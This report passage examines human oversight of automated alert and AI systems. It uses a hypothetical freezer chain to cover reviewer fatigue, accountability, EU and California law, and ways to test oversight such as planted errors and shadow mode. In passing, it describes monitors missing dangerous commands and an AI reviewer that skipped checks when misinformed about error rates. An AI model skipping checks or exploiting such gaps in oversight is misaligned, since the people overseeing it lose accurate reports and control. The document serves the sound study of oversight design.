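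Developers often train models on people's approvals. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour agents whose output is easy to skim, and the next round of oversight would be even weaker. The paper describes this as a potential loop and gives no case in which it has happened.

The best reply is that these faults come from one badly designed job, approving a stream of small actions, and that the job should be abolished. Software would check the small actions, and people would review plans and the few steps that nobody can undo. Anthropic's figures support this, since its automatic check did far better than people and was not subject to fatigue. Breast screening supports it too. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women that Sánchez summarises, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading work by 44%. This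 suggests that people working with AI do not inevitably get worse results, though the trial measured how well radiologists read with the AI and not how well they would read without it.

Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this. Their remedies include automatic checks and reviewing whole batches of work instead of single steps. But they argue that better tools are not enough, because no screen cures the fatigue of a long session or gives reviewers knowledge they lack. Someone also has to notice when the automatic check is wrong. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

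The current evidence for the argument is convincing on repeated approvals, where the decline appears within a single session. It is much weaker on lasting loss of skill, because the Norwegian trial found no such loss and the paper relies partly on people's own accounts of their work. A company can act on the evidence about repeated approvals without waiting for proof of lasting skill loss.

### How good the countermeasures are

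Independent checks have the best support, but a second check may miss the same things as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated to those of the automatic check, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it let through, but they caught six. The commands that the automatic check missed were apparently harder for people to catch as well. Two checks work best when they rely on different evidence, such as a detector that measures the air and a thermometer in the food.

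**Planted faults** are a good way to check whether people are paying attention, as the same experiment shows, and they may also improve attention. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained the object, and 30% when only 1% did. Planting faults makes faults less rare, so people may miss fewer of them. But that was a short laboratory task, and at work planted faults take up the time of people who may already have too many alerts. The chain could start with one harmless test a month for each manager. It should tell managers that tests occur, and never let a test lead to real food being thrown away.

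Limits on reviews per shift make sense because the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5% over a session. Limits can't do much alone, because even fresh testers let five out of six dangerous commands through. The time allowed for each review matters too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found it frustrating and ineffective. They were happier when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline cases. A limit works better with a rule about which cases to spend the time on.

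Rotation is often recommended, but there is little evidence for it. Yu and colleagues suggest it, along with a second look at anyone who approves a long run of changes, but they tested neither. The Enbridge accident suggests when rotation might help. The second shift took over a quiet pipeline, and its lead did not hear about the leak alarm. The third shift heard about the supposed column separation, but one of its operators was unconvinced, went back through the recorded pressures, and found the sudden drop at Marshall. The new operator helped by checking the raw data instead of relying on the previous shift's conclusion. This was still not enough, because the decision lay with a manager who preferred the old explanation.

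**Practice without the system** has the weakest direct evidence of the five. The colonoscopy studies measured whether skill declined but didn't test whether practice preserved it. The argument for practice is that some events are too rare for staff to learn about through work alone. Few of the Enbridge staff involved had ever seen a rupture, and they knew leaks mainly from a yearly exercise. Operators, analysts and supervisors also trained separately, so they had never practiced disagreeing with one another. The NTSB recommended that they train as teams twice a year. For the freezer chain, a drill could have a manager spend half an hour on a quiet afternoon with the raw readings from an old incident, working out what is wrong and whom to call without the system's brief.

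## Assigning accountability

A manager who has practised on old incidents can still approve the wrong discard. The chain then has to decide how much responsibility falls on the manager and how much on the people who built the system, wrote its rules and staffed the shift.

### What a person needs in order to answer for a decision

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight of a system. The person must be able to change what happens, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. Meeting the first three is enough to make someone morally responsible. A manager who knows that the food is frozen and discards it out of spite is therefore responsible for the loss, but is not an effective overseer because they fail the fourth condition.

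A night manager is fairly answerable for a decision when they have enough knowledge, enough time, the power to act otherwise, and no penalty for using that power. The manager has to know what the detector measured, what it could have missed and what each button does, but doesn't have to understand the detector's mathematics. The time allowed has to include the walk to the freezer. The power to act otherwise has to be real, and Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options" such as pressing a broken stop button or raising objections in a workplace where nobody acts on them.

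The fourth requirement is the easiest to overlook. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on mistaken assumptions about oversight. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated demands for the repayment of welfare benefits, but many sent them out without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

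A company can calculate how strongly its penalties discourage an override. Suppose the freezer chain's night manager can either approve a discard or hold the food, unsold, until someone checks it in the morning. Holding food that really has thawed wastes $100, while discarding good food wastes $3,000. If q is the probability that the proposed discard is wrong, the chain gains from a hold when

q × $3,000 > (1 − q) × $100

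which means when q is above about 3%. Now suppose a needless hold costs the manager $90 in bonus, while a wrong approval costs only $10, because the system recommended it. The manager gains from a hold only when q × $10 > (1 − q) × $90, or when q is above 90%. If one proposed discard in ten is wrong, the chain would want a typical proposal held and the manager would approve it. Retraining the manager wouldn't help, because the bonus scheme causes the problem.

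### Why blame falls on the nearest person

After an accident, people often blame whoever last touched the controls, whether or not that person met the conditions for responsibility. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, and this protects the technology's reputation.

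One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it was losing water through a jammed valve. News coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the gauge operators used instead was misleading. It also had no indicator for a set of backup valves that someone had left closed after a test two days earlier. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

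Formal rules can produce the same result. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Elish explains that under certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure after that counts as the pilot's. The freezer chain would make the same mistake if its specification required only that the discard system wait for approval, because every wrong discard would then count as the manager's error.

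Elish does not deny that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. The article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a few well-known accidents can't show how common the pattern is. It also includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. The blame went to the manufacturer. Elish points out that the operators had no way to see the fault, and that the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry.

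One simple precaution is to find out what the equipment did before deciding what the person did wrong. Similarly, when a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS recommends that investigators ask why the system allowed more alerts than the controller could manage and why the procedures didn't lead to a timely response.

### Dividing the duties before anything goes wrong

A company can make scapegoating harder by assigning duties in advance. Suppose a freezer's air sensor reports a rise to 6 °C at 1:30 one morning. The night manager, who covers four stores, is dealing with a power cut at another one. At 3:40 the system proposes discarding the stock, and at 3:42 the manager approves. In the morning, a technician finds the sensor hanging loose against the defrost heater. The compressor ran normally all night, and the chain has thrown away $3,000 of food that is still frozen hard.

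The inquiry finds a failure in every role.

| Role | Standing duty | What went wrong with freezer 812 |
|---|---|---|
| Responder (the night manager) | Make the required check, or hold the food if that is impossible | Approved the discard without taking the food's temperature |
| Owner of the alert rules | Decide which checks are compulsory and end temporary exceptions on time | Made the temperature entry optional during a heatwave and forgot to change it back |
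| Owner of the model | Test each version and tell users what it can't detect | Released a version that ignored the compressor's current when judging the stock |
| Supplier of the sensors | Warn customers of known faults and coming changes | Knew for a year that the brackets worked loose before warning head office |
| Management | Provide staff, tools and time, and accept or refuse the remaining risk | Filed the warning, left a broken thermometer unreplaced, and set a five-minute target for discards |

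The manager had the power to hold the food but little support for using it. The screen did not show that the compressor was running, and the store's only thermometer was broken, which the manager had reported twice. Holding the food would also have meant missing the target. The manager should still have held it and bears some responsibility, but most of the responsibility lies with management, which had received both the supplier's warning and the reports about the thermometer.

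If the thermometer had instead worked, the screen had shown a running compressor, and the chain had no target for discards, the same tap at 3:42 would have been mainly the manager's failure. Nobody can distinguish the two cases from the approval alone.

The chain should correct both failures instead of trying to divide blame for the $3,000 among their owners by percentage. Either fixing the bracket or using the compressor's current in the model would have saved the food.

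Each duty needs one named owner, though in a small company one person may have several. The chain can't give instructions to the supplier's staff, so its contract must require the supplier to report known faults promptly, announce updates before installing them, and hand over its logs after an incident. Without advance notice of updates, the supplier could change how the system assesses food, and the model's owner would be accountable for a version that nobody at the chain had tested.

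### What the record has to hold

The inquiry into freezer 812 depends on knowing what the manager saw at 3:42, but by morning the live screen shows something else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for a record that connects the source data to the recommendation, the decision, the action and its effect. The record for one discard could be short.

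| Item | Entry for freezer 812 |
|---|---|
| Data shown | Air at 6 °C since 1:30; compressor current available but not displayed |
| Recommendation | Discard all stock, sent at 3:40 |
| Model version | 4.2, installed nine days earlier |
| Rule in force | Discard rule 7, with the temperature entry optional since July |
| Decision | Approved by the night manager at 3:42 |
| Reason | None entered |
| Outcome | Sensor loose, food still frozen, $3,000 lost |

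Without the first entry, the manager would look careless, because anyone who opens the freezer's file the next day can see that the compressor was running. The system should save a copy of the screen, since a link to the data would also show later corrections. The model version and the rule connect the loss to changes other people made. If six stores discarded good food in the nine days after version 4.2 arrived, the chain should investigate the model before the managers.

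The chain has to record approvals as carefully as overrides. If only people who override the system must give a reason, the log will document their mistakes but contain almost nothing about the mistakes of people who agreed with it. Someone other than the manager should enter the outcome. The manager should be able to add a comment, but neither the manager nor the software should be able to change earlier entries.

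### Whether oversight excuses a bad system

Good records and clear duties don't settle whether the company should have been using the system at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human oversight can make this problem worse. Green examined 41 policy documents and found that they let governments use doubtful algorithms as long as a person supervises them. This supervision gives little protection when people miss the algorithms' errors, but it lets officials and suppliers promote an algorithm as better than people and still blame the person supervising it when it fails.

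Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, which the chief called "sloppy". Yet the chief had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they were not the ones who chose to buy a system known to have low accuracy on Black faces, or to use it in a city with a large Black population.

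Green would hold the institution accountable first. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. A private company has no electorate, but its management can sign a similar document. For the discard system, the document would state the detector's error rate, how many wrong discards managers stopped in a trial, and who accepted the risk of the ones they missed.

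Sterz and colleagues read the evidence more hopefully. They accept that results are mixed, but cite cases where operators caught a system's errors, and argue that researchers increasingly understand what helps operators do this. In one promising design, the system produces a set of possible answers that includes the correct one with a guaranteed probability. The system acts on its own if the set contains only one answer, and a person chooses if there are several. On certain tasks, people restricted to such a set made more accurate decisions. Faas and colleagues add that designers can't prevent ill will, but can make good intentions more likely by creating oversight work that people find meaningful.

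The EDPS paper largely shares Green's expectations of human oversight, but its recommendations are closer to those of Sterz and colleagues. It rejects several assumptions, including that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case, that operators will know what to do when it does, and that oversight can make up for a defective system. It cites an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. Giving them an override button and more time would not have made them protect applicants.

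For that reason, the EDPS also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build distrust into the institution. Organisations would justify each system in writing, rotate the people who oversee it, have several people share decisions, limit each overseer's powers, publish test results for both the system and its oversight, and let those affected go to court. These measures make more sense for decisions about loans or jobs than for a freezer alert, because the person harmed by such a decision is outside the company and may never learn the reason for it.

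Green and the defenders of oversight both want evidence that oversight works before anyone relies on it. But Green also objects that if a system serves an unjust purpose, accurate oversight only makes the system easier to defend, and better design can't fix this. The objection applies to software that watches employees but hardly to a compressor alarm.

### The law, by type of alert

Many equipment and IT alerts fall outside the rules on AI and automated decisions, which mainly protect public safety and people who are the subject of a decision. An alert that a shop freezer is warming, a server is slow or ice is running low usually involves neither. Food safety, workplace safety and contract law still apply.

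The table shows the position in December 2026 for the EU's AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy regulations.

| Subject of the alert | High-risk under the AI Act? | Covered by Article 22 of the GDPR? | Covered in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop freezer, slow server, low stock, product price | Usually not | No | No |
| Fault in an electricity or water supply | Yes, if the AI is a safety component | No | No |
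| Suspicious payment by a consumer | Not as credit scoring, which excludes fraud detection | If software in effect decides and the consequences are serious | Possibly, if software alone refuses a financial service |
| A consumer's creditworthiness | Yes | If the lender relies heavily on the score | If no person is properly involved |
| An employee's performance | Yes, if the AI is meant to evaluate staff | If software in effect decides and the consequences are serious | If no person is properly involved in decisions such as pay or dismissal |

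The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can qualify as high-risk under the EU AI Act. It can be part of a product that EU safety law regulates, or its intended use can be listed in Annex III of the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Leaving the decision to a person doesn't remove a system from the high-risk list. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a companion document, classification depends only on the system's intended purpose. A supplier can claim an exemption for a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. Suppliers also can't avoid classification by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the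 Commission would assess linked parts together, including AI agents that work in sequence. Software that only gathers facts about a loan applicant may therefore still be high-risk if those facts shape the decision. The credit category excludes software that assesses only companies, so it would not cover an alert about a corporate customer's finances.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the list covers safety components in six areas of infrastructure: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* gives examples from the draft guidelines. Detecting anomalies in electricity grid data to monitor critical functions such as grid stability is high-risk, but managing trouble tickets or predicting network load is not, even in critical digital infrastructure.

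The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act in July, narrows what counts as a safety component. A system has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant only for convenience, efficiency or better performance don't qualify. However, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* interprets the Commission's guidance as also counting the consequences of a malfunction, so a company that labels its software "optimisation" should still assess who could get hurt if it fails.

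Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act divide the duties for high-risk systems between the supplier and the company that uses them. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the company must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at their workplace.

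These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The amendment took machinery out of the full high-risk regime and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, which should apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). A company that uses AI in a safety cut-out on an industrial machine should therefore watch those rules. A lighter duty also covers ordinary alert systems that use AI. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the amendment dropped the earlier obligation to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

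Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

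In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for companies to avoid the GDPR's limits on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If the score had counted only as preparation, the applicant would have had no useful rights against either company, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

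The ruling matters for any company that buys scores about people. If a payment company closes the account of every customer whom a supplier's software rates as a likely fraudster, the supplier may be making the decision. Blocking one purchase for an hour is less likely to have a significant enough effect. The EDPS paper, which offers no legal interpretation, goes further and recommends, as good practice, treating a system as automated wherever people rely heavily on its recommendations.

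An audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk system in 95% of cases. Like an override rate, that figure doesn't show how well they reviewed the cases. To show real involvement, a company needs evidence of what its reviewers checked, which is another use for the decision record. The rule may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed GDPR amendments are still under negotiation.

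Regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act define automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. They apply when businesses use it for significant decisions about financial services, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses must tell people before using the technology, explain on request how it works, and in many cases let people opt out. Instead of an opt-out, a business can often offer an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision.

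A decision falls outside these California regulations if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A clerk who approves every recommendation without reading it does not meet the second requirement. Many banks' records are exempt because federal financial privacy law covers them. California's separate employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply even when software only helps a person decide. They prohibit discriminatory use and require employers to keep the related records for four years.

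The freezer chain could come under these rules by changing how it uses its existing decision records, which show how quickly each manager responds and how often each one overrides the system. If the chain had stores in the EU and used AI to rank managers from those records for promotion or dismissal, the ranking would be a high-risk use from December 2027, although the freezer alerts would not. The ranking would also give managers a new reason to approve whatever the system proposes.

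## Testing the arrangement and moving the line

The freezer chain's records show which discards managers approved, but an approval looks the same whether or not the manager checked the food. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 AI systems in use across 26 fields, which found that 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation. The chain can't learn from published research how well its own managers review discards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work.

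The simplest test is whether managers can stop the system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends drills that time how long a halt takes. A manager could refuse a test discard and switch off a running backup compressor while a colleague times it. The drill might show that the compressor runs for another 40 minutes because only head office has the password.

### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what the chain needs to know about its managers' decisions.

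| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right advice | Right recommendations accepted ÷ all right ones | It is perfect for someone who approves everything |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong ones | It is perfect for someone who refuses everything |
| Time to decide | Time from the alert to the decision | A fast decision may be skilled or careless |
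| Faults caught without an alert | Faults people found first ÷ all known faults the system missed | It leaves out faults that nobody found |
| Harm avoided | Losses prevented, minus losses from wrong refusals and the cost of review | It depends on a guess about what would have happened |

Suppose the system proposes 100 discards, of which ten are wrong. Managers accept 85 of the 90 right proposals (94%) and three of the ten wrong ones (30%). The gap of 64 percentage points measures how well they distinguish good advice from bad; someone who tossed a coin would accept about half of each, for a gap of about zero. Stopping seven wrong discards saves $21,000 of food. The five needless holds cost $500 and the 100 reviews cost $1,500, so the net harm avoided is $19,000.

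Time to decide is easy to measure but a poor guide to quality. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new screen for checking an AI agent's work. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. *Counting the Bandages* found in an experiment with an AI reviewer that speed can come from skipping checks. When the prompt gave an error rate one-tenth of the drafts' true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

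### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a system runs on live data and records what it would have done, without acting. The chain could run the automatic compressor start in shadow mode, then compare each proposed start with what the technician found.

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) suggests a quick test for software teams. A team takes its noisiest alert and gives an AI agent read access to the monitoring data. Each time the alert fires, the agent posts its diagnosis before any engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often an engineer concluded anything the agent had not.

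This takes little effort, but the team should hide the agent's diagnosis until an engineer has recorded one. Two weeks may also be too short. An alert that fires five times a day gives 70 cases in that time, and even if the agent and the engineers agreed on all 70, they could still disagree in about 4% of future cases. The agent and the engineers could also agree and both be wrong, so the team needs to find out what the fault actually was.

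Shadow mode can't show the effects of actions that the system only proposes. For example, starting twelve backup compressors at once might trip a breaker, and the chain wouldn't discover this from recorded proposals. The chain also won't always learn whether a proposal was right. If the system proposes moving stock and a manager moves it, nobody finds out whether the stock would have thawed where it was. A successful run therefore justifies a small-scale trial of the system but not a full rollout.

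### Planted wrong recommendations

A good detector produces little wrong advice, so the chain can plant some to measure how often managers accept it. The system sends a manager a false proposal to discard food, records the answer, and then reveals the test before anyone touches the food. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a similar "mystery shopping" exercise with deliberately misleading information.

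Suppose managers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, a rate of 70%. With so few tests, luck matters a great deal. For a measured rate p from n tests, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the range of true rates that fit the result with 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

Catching 14 of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85% for the true catch rate. Catching 70 of 100 would narrow it to about 60% to 78%.

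Whether 20 tests are enough depends on the action. At the bottom of the range, managers would stop 4.8 of every ten wrong discards and save $14,400, far more than the $2,000 that reviews and needless holds cost, so the chain can keep that review without further testing. For stock moves, the same catch rate would save $1,920 per 100 proposals. That is only $420 more than the reviews cost, and one wrongly refused move could cancel that gain, so the chain needs more tests. At one test a month, a single manager would take 20 months to complete 20, so it makes sense to pool results from many managers to judge the arrangement rather than individuals.

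Planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had twelve AI models review code that describes computer chips. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which other models had made while writing the code, but only 9 of 504 bugs planted in the same designs. They also rejected about a fifth of the correct designs, which a test containing only errors would not reveal. The chain should replay real mistakes, such as the loose sensor on freezer 812, and mix in correct proposals.

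Airports have long experience with planted errors. Many insert images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags, and under EU rules, screeners who find too few must retrain and pass a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the planted threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% of them unrealistic in some way. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. A hit rate that includes obvious fakes overstates how well screeners would find a real weapon.

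Planting errors also changes the behaviour that the chain is trying to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of images. Adding 50 test images that contained a T, with feedback after each, helped them find more of the rare Ts in the other images. When there were two kinds of target, students improved mainly at finding the kind that appeared more often in the test images. A manager who has seen five planted sensor faults may therefore get better at spotting loose sensors but not a wrong circuit list. The catch rate may also fall if the tests stop.

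### Random re-review

Re-review measures how managers handle the system's real mistakes. The chain picks past decisions at random, and a second person judges each one without seeing the first person's answer. For discards, the second person has to do this before the food is thrown away, perhaps by holding one approved discard in ten for another thermometer reading. The ICO recommends deciding in advance, and writing down, the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. It also recommends having a way to overturn decisions in case one reviewer's judgement is consistently bad.

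Re-review combined with planted errors can show whether managers tend to miss the same errors as the system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the system's errors by their miss rate on independently planted errors. If managers miss 60% of the detector's real errors and 30% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2. They may be relying on the same faulty readings as the detector, or the planted errors may be too easy. Either way, the chain can't assume that managers will catch 70% of real errors.

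The sample should include freezers that raised no alert. In the simulation of US food-assistance payments, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* varied the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged. When that share fell from 100% to 60%, the number of jurisdictions that met the error target dropped from 21 to 17 if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 if they also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases.

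### System alone, person alone, and both

Because review can also add errors, the chain has to compare three arrangements on the same kind of case: the system alone, managers who see its proposal, and managers who don't. It can do this without letting the system act. The system stores a proposal for every alert, which gives the result for the system alone. The chain then shows managers that proposal for a randomly chosen half of the alerts and only the freezer's condition for the rest.

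*Counting the Bandages* recommends that an auditor then check the final decisions without knowing which arrangement produced them. If the system alone gets 10% wrong, managers alone 8% and both together 4%, the combination is worth paying for. If both together get 9% wrong, the system's proposals are making the managers' decisions worse, and the chain should stop showing managers the proposals.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who reviewed court judgments with and without an AI assistant. The judgments were against people who had not responded to debt claims. With the assistant, reviewers made 62% fewer errors in checking the balance owed and 48% fewer in checking the debtor's address. They also took 24% to 34% less time, depending on the requirement. These results show that the assistant helps reviewers, but a company would also need results for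 the assistant alone to know whether adding a human reviewer improves them.

When one arrangement is faster and another is more accurate, the earlier break-even calculation can also use minutes as its unit. In an example from *Counting the Bandages*, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, so it is worth using if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

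### Recording who oversees what

These tests produce results for different people. A night manager can act on a wrong proposal, but not on a detector whose error rate has doubled across 50 stores. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system, the task or the organisation. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. In each layer, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and they can pass a problem to another layer. For the freezers, the layers might look like this:

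| Layer | Who | What they monitor | What they decide | How they can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Night manager | Alerts and the food's temperature | Whether this proposal is right | Refuse it or hold the food |
| Systemic | Owner of the model | Weekly error rates by store and version | Whether errors exceed the tolerance | Restore the old version or withdraw a permission |
| Compliance | Food safety manager | Re-reviews, discard records and complaints | Whether practice meets food law | Suspend an action or require changes |

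The framework includes a template in which a company first describes the task and its risks, the AI system and its known failure modes, the people who use it, and the organisation around them. For each layer, the company then records the purpose of oversight, the tools and how they might fail, who is responsible and with what authority, and how often each step happens. It can leave out layers that don't apply.

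Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, software scores video interviews. Writing down the roles revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

A completed template describes an arrangement but does not show that it works, and Gaube and colleagues list evaluation among the unsolved problems. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes the same difficulty with checklists, which are inexpensive but may rest on the assumption that oversight is effective. Experiments can test that assumption, but they require more money and expertise. The chain could add the latest test result to each row of the template, so that untested rows stand out.

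The choice of test depends on the layer's purpose. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals. Handover means that people can take over when the system fails, which a drill can test. Error detection means that people notice wrong outputs, which requires testing with planted errors and re-review. Synergy means that people and the system together do better than either alone, which only the three-way comparison can establish.

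### Letting the system carry out one type of action

By the earlier cost comparison, the chain should let the system start backup compressors by itself. But the $2 cost of a wrong start doesn't include injury to a technician who has a hand inside the machine. Suppose the system proposes 3,000 starts in shadow mode and none would have endangered anyone. If the true rate of dangerous starts is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that still fits the result with 95% confidence:

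p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 ÷ n

For 3,000 cases, p is about 0.1%, which would still allow ten dangerous starts a year if there are 10,000 starts. The result also applies only to cases like those tested. If the chain collected them all in winter, they don't cover a heatwave. Twelve starts caused by one tripped breaker are closer to one case than to twelve. A switch that cuts the power whenever someone opens the compressor's cover would protect technicians better than another 3,000 clean cases.

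The same formula shows how long it would take to justify allowing other actions without review. *Counting the Bandages* uses it to calculate how many outputs a person must check, without finding an error, before it makes sense to stop checking. For stock moves, review cost more than it saved once the chance of error was below 7.75%, so 38 correct moves in a row would be enough for the group in which the detector is most confident. For discards, even a perfect reviewer saves more than the review costs only if the error rate is above 0.5% ($15 ÷ $3,000). Showing that the rate is lower would take 598 correct proposals in a row, or about three years at 200 discards a year.

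For the compressor start, the chain could proceed as follows:

1. Define the action narrowly. The system may send one command, and only to freezers with a working cover switch and no open repair job.
2. Name the person who grants the permission, and write down the conditions for withdrawing it before the results come in.
3. Run the system in shadow mode, including in summer.
4. Test the rollback by having a manager stop a compressor that the system has started. Check that it stays off.
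5. Allow automatic starts in 20 stores, with at most 50 starts an hour across them.
6. Have a technician check a random 100 starts each month.
7. Extend the permission to more stores in stages, and let it lapse after six months unless its owner renews it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls these limits an action envelope and allows only people to change it. The paper hypothesizes, but does not test, that when there are many actions, checking a random sample will catch more errors than approving each one. A check after the fact is useful only if someone can still repair the damage. For decisions about people, draft UK guidance doesn't count spot checks as meaningful human involvement and requires someone to review each decision before it takes effect, according to *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

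The chain could withdraw the permission under these conditions:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The system starts a compressor while someone is working on it | Stop all automatic starts immediately |
| At least 20 of the 100 sampled starts were wrong | Require a manager's approval until someone finds the cause |
| The system reaches 50 starts in an hour | Hold further starts for a manager |
| The detector or the sensors change | Return to shadow mode |
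| A rollback drill fails or nobody does the monthly check | Suspend the permission until someone has put this right |

If the usual error rate is 10%, a monthly sample of 100 would by chance contain 20 or more wrong starts only about once in 500 months. The wasted electricity hardly matters, but managers also use the same detector to help decide when to move or discard food, so a jump in its errors needs an explanation.

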